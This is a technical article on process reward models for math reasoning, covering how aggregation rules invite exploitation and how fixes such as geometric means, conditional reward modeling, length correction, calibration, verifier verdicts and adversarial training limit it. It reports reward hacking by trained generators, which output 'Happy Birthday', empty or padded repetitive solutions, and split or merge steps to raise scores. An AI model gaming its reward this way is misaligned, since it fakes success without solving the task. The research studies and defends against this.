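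Even with PURE, a model trained on the minimum step score alone started at iteration 270 to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues point out that the PRM's score is based only on the text so far, so it can't reflect that no solution will follow. A response that makes no claims also contains no errors for the PRM to penalize, so its minimum score can stay high. Tiwari and colleagues' generator failed in much the same way when trained on a minimum, learning to write a single empty sentence.

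Scoring a solution by its minimum step score doesn't discourage repetition either, because a repeated step doesn't lower the solution's score if it scores above the lowest step. In a run that combined PRM scores with known answers and doubled the weight of the PRM scores, long and highly repetitive solutions with right answers first appeared at iteration 361. Training collapsed four iterations later.

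### Which incentives reach best-of-N

Cheng and colleagues also used their PRM for search, using the same approximation to the minimum to choose among 1,024 solutions from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy was 62.6% on MATH, compared with 57.4% for majority vote, and 91.6% on GSM8K, compared with 89.7%. The PRM was therefore still useful for choosing among this many samples, even though it eventually rewarded "Happy Birthday" in training. This is probably because the generator almost never answers a mathematics problem that way unless training has taught it to.

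Splitting and merging are more likely to affect search, because ordinary samples already differ in number of steps. None of the studies cited here compares the step counts of the solutions that the three rules select, so the following predictions are inferences from the formulas.

Best-of-N should tend to select solutions with merged steps when it ranks solutions by their minimum step score, and more strongly when it ranks them by the product of their step scores, because extra step boundaries tend to lower both. Zheng's deletion test supports this prediction for the product.

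The last-step rule gives a model no direct reason to split or merge steps, so what matters is how the solution ends. The closest parallel in training is the generator that appended a solved problem, since the PRM's last score also comes after all the text. Best-of-N could exploit the rule in this way only if some samples continued past their answer, and a format check would remove those samples.

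When best-of-N ranks solutions by their average step score, splitting steps can help a wrong solution win. Suppose a wrong solution has one step scored 0.20 and all its other steps scored 0.95. Its average is 0.76 with 4 steps and 0.91 with 20, enough to beat a right solution that averages 0.90. Gao and colleagues showed a similar effect without any training. When they repeated a solution's last sentence enough times, its average score rose above the original's. The sum of log-odds, which did well in Wang and colleagues' tests on PaLM 2, has a related weakness because every added step with a score above 0.5 increases it.

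### Which incentives reach beam search

Beam search may favor small steps under all three rules when pruning, even if the rule favors merged steps in the final choice. Unfinished candidates in a round all have the same number of steps, so a candidate scores better when each step carries less risk of error. Suppose two partial solutions to the notebook problem share a first step scored 0.95. One continues with "7 × 4 − 5 = 23", scored 0.88, and the other with "7 × 4 = 28", scored 0.96.

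| Pruning score | After 7 × 4 − 5 = 23 | After 7 × 4 = 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Last step | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The second candidate scores higher under every rule, although it has completed less of the solution. If the search keeps only one candidate, it drops the one that has already reached the answer. As with the preference for planning steps under summed scores, a low-risk step earns a high score. A search that keeps choosing such steps could run out of rounds before reaching an answer.

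The example assumes a PRM trained on correctness labels. With value labels, an ideal PRM would score the first candidate at least as high, because the discount is already subtracted, which leaves less to get wrong. Small steps should then have no advantage, unless the PRM overestimates how likely they are to lead to the right answer.

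## Changes to scoring that reduce exploitation

A designer can change the aggregation rule, retrain the PRM, or change how search uses the scores. Each change below blocks some of the ways wrong solutions get high scores, but none blocks all of them.

### Correcting the product for the number of steps

The geometric mean is the K-th root of the product of K step scores. It depends on the average penalty per step instead of the total, so a solution no longer gains by having few steps. In the earlier example with candidates A to D, it picks A, the only correct solution, which scores 0.907, compared with 0.890 for D, 0.855 for B and 0.747 for C. Zheng notes that research on scoring text sequences had already shown that uncorrected products have a length bias.

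The correction lets easy steps dilute a bad one, because any added step that scores above the current geometric mean raises it. The table shows the effect of adding steps scored 0.98, such as restatements of the problem, to candidate C, whose second line scored 0.35.

| Easy steps added to C | Minimum | Product | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.232 | 0.794 | 0.747 |
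| 5 | 0.35 | 0.210 | 0.887 | 0.856 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.198 | 0.908 | 0.883 |
| 13 | 0.35 | 0.179 | 0.928 | 0.909 |

C overtakes A after 8 easy steps under the plain average and after 13 under the geometric mean. The difference is much larger when the PRM gives the error a very low score. If the bad line had scored 0.01, C would need 59 easy steps under the geometric mean and 13 under the average.

*Grounding the Score* (2026) uses the geometric mean to choose among eight solutions to problems that involve images. The geometric mean was the best or nearly the best of five rules. In two sets of tests, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 37.2% to 46.8% and from 45.4% to 55.2%. Little of that gain comes from the geometric mean itself, because rules based on the share of correct steps or the position of the first error gave similar results.

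Zhang and colleagues' objection to multiplying value estimates also applies to the geometric mean. In the earlier example of a correct solution by an unusual route, the value estimates rise from 0.20 to 0.97, but their geometric mean is only 0.48.

### Training the product as a whole

Conditional Reward Modeling, the method of *Linking Process to Outcome*, keeps the product but trains the PRM so that the product itself predicts success. Let h(t) be the probability that step t takes the solution into a wrong state, from which it can't reach the right answer, given that no earlier step did. By the chain rule, the probability that the solution is still sound after step t is

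S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The solution score is S(T), where T is the last step. Training raises S(T) for solutions with the right answer and lowers it for the others. For a wrong solution whose first error is at step z, training also raises the probability that the model assigns to exactly that position:

h(z) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(z − 1))

S(t) means the same thing in every solution, so scores can be compared between solutions. Some PRMs learn only to rank the steps within a solution. Adding a constant to all of a solution's scores doesn't change that ranking, so a score of 0.8 in one solution may be worth no more than 0.6 in another.

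Training on the whole product also counteracts the bias against long solutions. For S(T) to reach 0.90, the factors must average 0.974 in a 4-step solution and 0.995 in a 20-step one, and training pushes them towards those values. A model that learns this imperfectly and gives every sound step 0.98 would still score the 4-step solution 0.92 and the 20-step one 0.67.

The table shows best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 with solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The PRMs share a 3-billion-parameter base model and the Math-Shepherd training data.

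| Selection method | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.2% | 46.0% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.8% |
| Outcome reward model | 51.6% | 51.4% | 51.8% | 49.0% | 49.2% |
| Ordinary PRM, minimum | 54.2% | 55.2% | 55.2% | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | 53.0% | 56.4% | 56.6% | 55.8% | 56.6% |
| The same without first-error labels | 47.0% | 44.2% | 41.6% | 39.2% | 38.2% |

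Conditional Reward Modeling is 1.2 points less accurate than the ordinary PRM at N = 8 but 2.0 points (ten problems) more accurate at N = 128. Its accuracy hardly changes after N = 16, although the share of problems with at least one correct candidate rises from 79.2% to 90.2%. Larger pools don't reduce its accuracy, but it doesn't select most of the additional correct solutions.

The last row is the clearest evidence in the study that the chain rule alone gives no protection. The model has the same formula and the same final-answer labels, yet it loses 8.8 points as the pool grows, more than the plain outcome reward model. First-error labels for a tenth of the data were enough to raise accuracy at N = 128 to 47.6%.

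In beam search, S(t) also serves as the pruning score. These are the results on MATH-500, where N is the number of candidates per round:

| Base model of the PRM | Method | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Ordinary PRM | 51.8% | 55.7% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Conditional | 54.1% | 58.4% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary PRM | 52.1% | 55.7% | 59.9% | 60.1% |
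| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Conditional | 56.1% | 60.6% | 62.9% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary PRM | 37.9% | 39.7% | 40.1% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Conditional | 40.2% | 41.0% | 42.1% | 41.0% |

*Linking Process to Outcome* reports that the lead widens as N grows. It grows from 2.3 to 5.0 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but for the 7-billion-parameter model it is 3.9 points at both ends of the range. With Llama, accuracy dips at N = 100. Each figure is the best of three beam widths on the test problems, which somewhat inflates the results for every method.

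Two weaknesses remain. Because S(t) is a product, it can't recover from a mistaken low score. Training also raises every factor in a solution that reaches the right answer, so the model learns to accept wrong steps in those solutions.

Training a generator on these scores gives some further evidence about padding. The reward for each step is ln(1 − h), which is never positive, so extra steps can't increase the total. Generators trained on the ordinary PRM's scores began producing long, repetitive text, and their accuracy fell. A generator trained with Conditional Reward Modeling and no known answers reached 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 76.0% for PURE, which assigns credit using the minimum step score.

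### Removing the effect of step length

To offset the preference of PRMs for wordy steps, *CoLD* changes the step score to

g × (r − c) − α × ℓ

where r is the PRM's score, ℓ is the number of tokens in the step, and c and α are constants. The last term is a plain length penalty. The factor g, between 0 and 1, comes from a bias estimator, a second model meant to capture wordy style as well as raw length. It reads the step with random noise added, which makes the meaning harder to use and leaves mostly surface features.

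Joint training fits the PRM's score r and the estimator's output g so that r × g predicts the correctness labels. It also pushes the correlation between r and length towards zero and strengthens the correlation between g and length. This is meant to make the estimator, rather than the PRM, account for the effect of length.

The table shows the effect of each part when the PRM uses the minimum rule to choose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. GSM-Plus is a set of altered grade-school math problems.

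| Version | MATH-500 | GSM-Plus | Mean length of chosen solutions, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44.8% | 71.0% | 556 |
| Length penalty only | 44.8% | 71.5% | 495 |
| Penalty and bias estimator | 48.0% | 72.1% | 370 |
| Penalty, estimator and joint training | 49.2% | 73.8% | 313 |

The length penalty alone shortens the chosen solutions without making them noticeably more accurate. *CoLD* suggests that an indiscriminate penalty removes useful reasoning along with padding. With two weaker generators, the full method raised average accuracy by only 1.1 points. The main comparison doesn't include majority vote, so the gain from search over majority vote is unknown.

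*CoLD* corrects for the length of a step but not for the number of steps, so it can reward splitting. For example, with a penalty of α = 0.001 per token and ignoring the estimator, a 120-token step scored 0.90 drops to 0.78. If the same text is split into three 40-token steps, each scored 0.90, they drop only to 0.86, so the split version scores higher under the minimum rule.

A length penalty is also suitable only if the PRM favors long steps. It would worsen the errors of a scorer that favors short steps, like GPT-5-mini in the *LUCID* tests. Such a scorer would need the opposite correction.

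### Calibrated scores and the size of the search

A calibrated score matches the actual success rate, so 70% of solutions continued from a point scored 0.70 succeed. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found that even strong PRMs overestimate success, especially with weak generators and hard problems. This is partly because a PRM's input doesn't specify which generator will continue the solution.

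In one study, researchers sampled continuations from many points in solutions to 500 training problems and retrained the PRM's output layer to predict quantiles of the success rate. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate because the true rate should fall below it only about one time in ten. For a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between predicted and actual success on AIME problems fell from 51 to 7 percentage points.

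Calibration does not by itself improve selection. As Park and colleagues point out, any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order also keeps the ranking. This is true for the minimum and the last score, though such an adjustment can change rankings by product and the totals in a weighted vote. They use the calibrated score to set the number of samples and leave the ranking to the original PRM. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

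N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 0.99, this gives 7 samples when p is 0.5 and 44 when p is 0.1. If a PRM estimates p as 0.9 when it is actually 0.5, this gives 2 samples, which have only a 75% chance of including at least one correct solution.

The results below are for MATH-500, with a limit of 64 samples and the share of that budget in brackets.

| Generator | Always 64 samples | Adaptive, calibrated PRM | Adaptive, original PRM |
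|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 46.2% (64%) | 22.8% (2%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 85.4% | 83.7% (23%) | 79.9% (2%) |

In best-of-N on MATH-500, the benefit is less computation, with a small loss of accuracy. For beam search, Park and colleagues used the calibrated score to set the number of continuations per partial solution, up to eight. With a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 70.2% to 85.4% while the search used 40% of the usual budget. The smaller search may have exploited the PRM less, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and accuracy changed by only a point or two for most of the other generators.

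The formula counts a problem as solved once the pool contains a correct solution, so it assumes that the PRM always recognizes one. It also assigns the largest pools to the problems with the lowest estimated success, where correct candidates are rare. Dalal and colleagues' model predicts that in this situation a large pool favors a wrong candidate that scores high by luck.

### Scores with a measure of their own reliability

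Calibration improves the PRM's estimate of success, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* adds a second output that indicates how far to trust each estimate. For every step, its PRM predicts a mean success rate μ and a concentration κ, which together define a Beta distribution over the true rate. Each training label is the number of successful continuations out of 16. The model learns to give the observed count a high probability, so it can treat 12 successes out of 16 as a noisy measurement of the true rate rather than proof that the rate is exactly 0.75.

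The uncertainty of a step is the standard deviation of its distribution:

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

One version of the solution score averages μ − λσ over the steps, where μ is a step's estimated score, σ is the standard deviation of that estimate, and λ sets how much uncertainty lowers the score. σ shrinks as κ, the amount of support for the estimate, grows. With μ = 0.80, σ is 0.20 if κ is 3 and 0.04 if κ is 99, so with λ = 1 the first step counts as 0.60 and the second as 0.76. A wrong solution therefore loses more if its high score came from a noisy estimate than if it came from a firm one.

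The tests used mathematics problems with images and 16 solutions per problem. The selection rule averaged μ and subtracted a penalty for the share of steps with high uncertainty. Depending on the base model, accuracy over four benchmarks was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard PRM that ranks by average score. The training method and the selection rule changed together, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

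The same study also uses uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling:

1. Generate a small batch and give each solution a range, its score plus or minus a multiple of its average uncertainty.
2. Stop if the bottom of the leader's range is above the top of every other range.
3. Otherwise take the rival with the highest top end and cut it at its first low-scoring step, or at its most uncertain step if none scores low.
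4. Write new continuations from the cut and return to the comparison, up to 16 candidates in all.

With InternVL2.5-8B as the PRM's base model, the method with early stopping used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than best-of-16 and raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 points on each benchmark. Without early stopping, accuracy fell below best-of-16 on three of the four benchmarks and matched it on the fourth. The extra candidates evidently gave the PRM more chances to select a bad one, so stopping early limited exploitation as well as saving tokens.

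Learned reliability helps when the PRM is uncertain about the scores it gets wrong, but not when it is confident in them. The stopping rule makes confident errors worse, because a confidently overrated solution ends the search before a correct one appears. The scores are also averaged over steps, so here too easy steps can dilute the effect of a bad one.

### A separate verdict on the final answer

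Dilution is much less effective if a verdict on the final answer limits the range of the solution score. Suppose a solution scores 0.3 times its share of right steps if the verifier rejects it, and 0.5 plus half that share if the verifier accepts it. A rejected solution with nine of its ten steps right gets 0.27, while an accepted one with half its steps right gets 0.75. Splitting or padding cannot raise a rejected solution above an accepted one, and step scores only order the solutions within each group. The reward in *ScalePRM* that combines the share of right steps with a final verdict has the same property.

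Search then puts all its pressure on the verifier's verdict. If a verifier accepts each wrong solution independently with a probability of 5%, it will accept at least one 54% of the time in a pool with 15 wrong candidates and 96% of the time in a pool with 63. A correct solution that the verifier accepts can still win on its step scores, but one that it wrongly rejects cannot be selected. The appended problems in *ScalePRM* show that such a verdict can fail completely.

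Errors are also unlikely to be independent when one language model both writes the solutions and judges them. If the model misreads a problem when solving it, it may misread it the same way when judging, and would then accept every solution that contains the misreading. The approach is safest when solutions are checked by something other than a language model, such as tests that run a program.

### Training against a model that writes errors

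In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) search during training for wrong steps that the PRM accepts, so that it can learn to reject them. One model tries to make a correct step wrong by rewriting it, and the PRM judges whether the result is correct. The rewriting model gets +1 if the PRM accepts a wrong step, 0 if the PRM catches it, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The PRM gets +1 for each right judgement and −1 for each wrong one. Half of the PRM's training steps are correct ones from reference solutions, and the other half are errors by current and earlier versions of the rewriting model, so that the PRM keeps catching the earlier kinds of error.

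The errors became subtler during training. In a problem about rolling a die, the model at first miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the rules, and eventually it used a plain average of probabilities instead of a weighted one.

Juneja and colleagues tested the PRM with four generators on five mathematics benchmarks, allowing up to five samples per step. They report an average lead over the strongest competing PRM of 3.4 points, and of 5.3 points on JEEBench, which contains Indian engineering entrance exam problems. A simple average of the paper's individual results gives smaller leads of 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. On MATH-500, whose problems resemble the training data, the new PRM tied with its competitor on one generator and trailed it on the other three. The benefit appeared on unfamiliar problems, where PRMs are usually easiest to exploit.

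The PRM still accepted solutions that applied theorems without checking their conditions. It passed one that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate, and another that applied Jensen's inequality outside the region where it holds. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model was too weak to produce such errors, in which case the PRM never had to learn to detect them.

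A program labels each rewritten step by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference, so it could mark a valid but unusual step as wrong. Because the opponent changes one step at a time, the training does not cover solutions that omit, merge or repeat steps. Five samples per step is also a weak test of resistance to search.

### What a weighted vote can and can't prevent

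A weighted vote leaves the PRM unchanged and reduces the influence of any single score. One overrated solution adds at most 1 to its answer's total, so several moderately scored solutions with the right answer can outweigh it. Weighted voting brought only small gains in tests by Ding and colleagues.

The protection fails when many samples share the same wrong answer. If n solutions reach the right answer with average score s, and m solutions reach a wrong one with average score w, the right answer wins only if

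s / w > m / n

If the wrong answer is four times as common as the right one, its solutions must score less than a quarter as high on average for the right answer to win the score-weighted vote. An overoptimistic PRM that scores every solution between 0.5 and 1 makes this impossible, because the average scores can then differ by at most a factor of two. The right answer therefore loses whenever the wrong one is more than twice as common.

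Raising each solution's score to a power p before adding up the scores for each answer shows the trade-off. With p = 0 the method is majority vote, and as p grows it approaches best-of-N. Suppose a pool of 16 has five correct solutions scored 0.80 each, ten solutions with the same wrong answer scored 0.45 each, and one overrated solution with a different wrong answer scored 0.99. Bold marks the winning answer.

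| Power p | Right answer | Common wrong answer | Overrated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (majority vote) | 5.00 | **10.00** | 1.00 |
| 1 (weighted vote) | 4.00 | **4.50** | 0.99 |
| 2 | **3.20** | 2.03 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.00 | **0.90** |

Only the intermediate power gives the right answer here. A low power works better when lucky or exploited scores are the greater danger, and a high one when common mistakes are.
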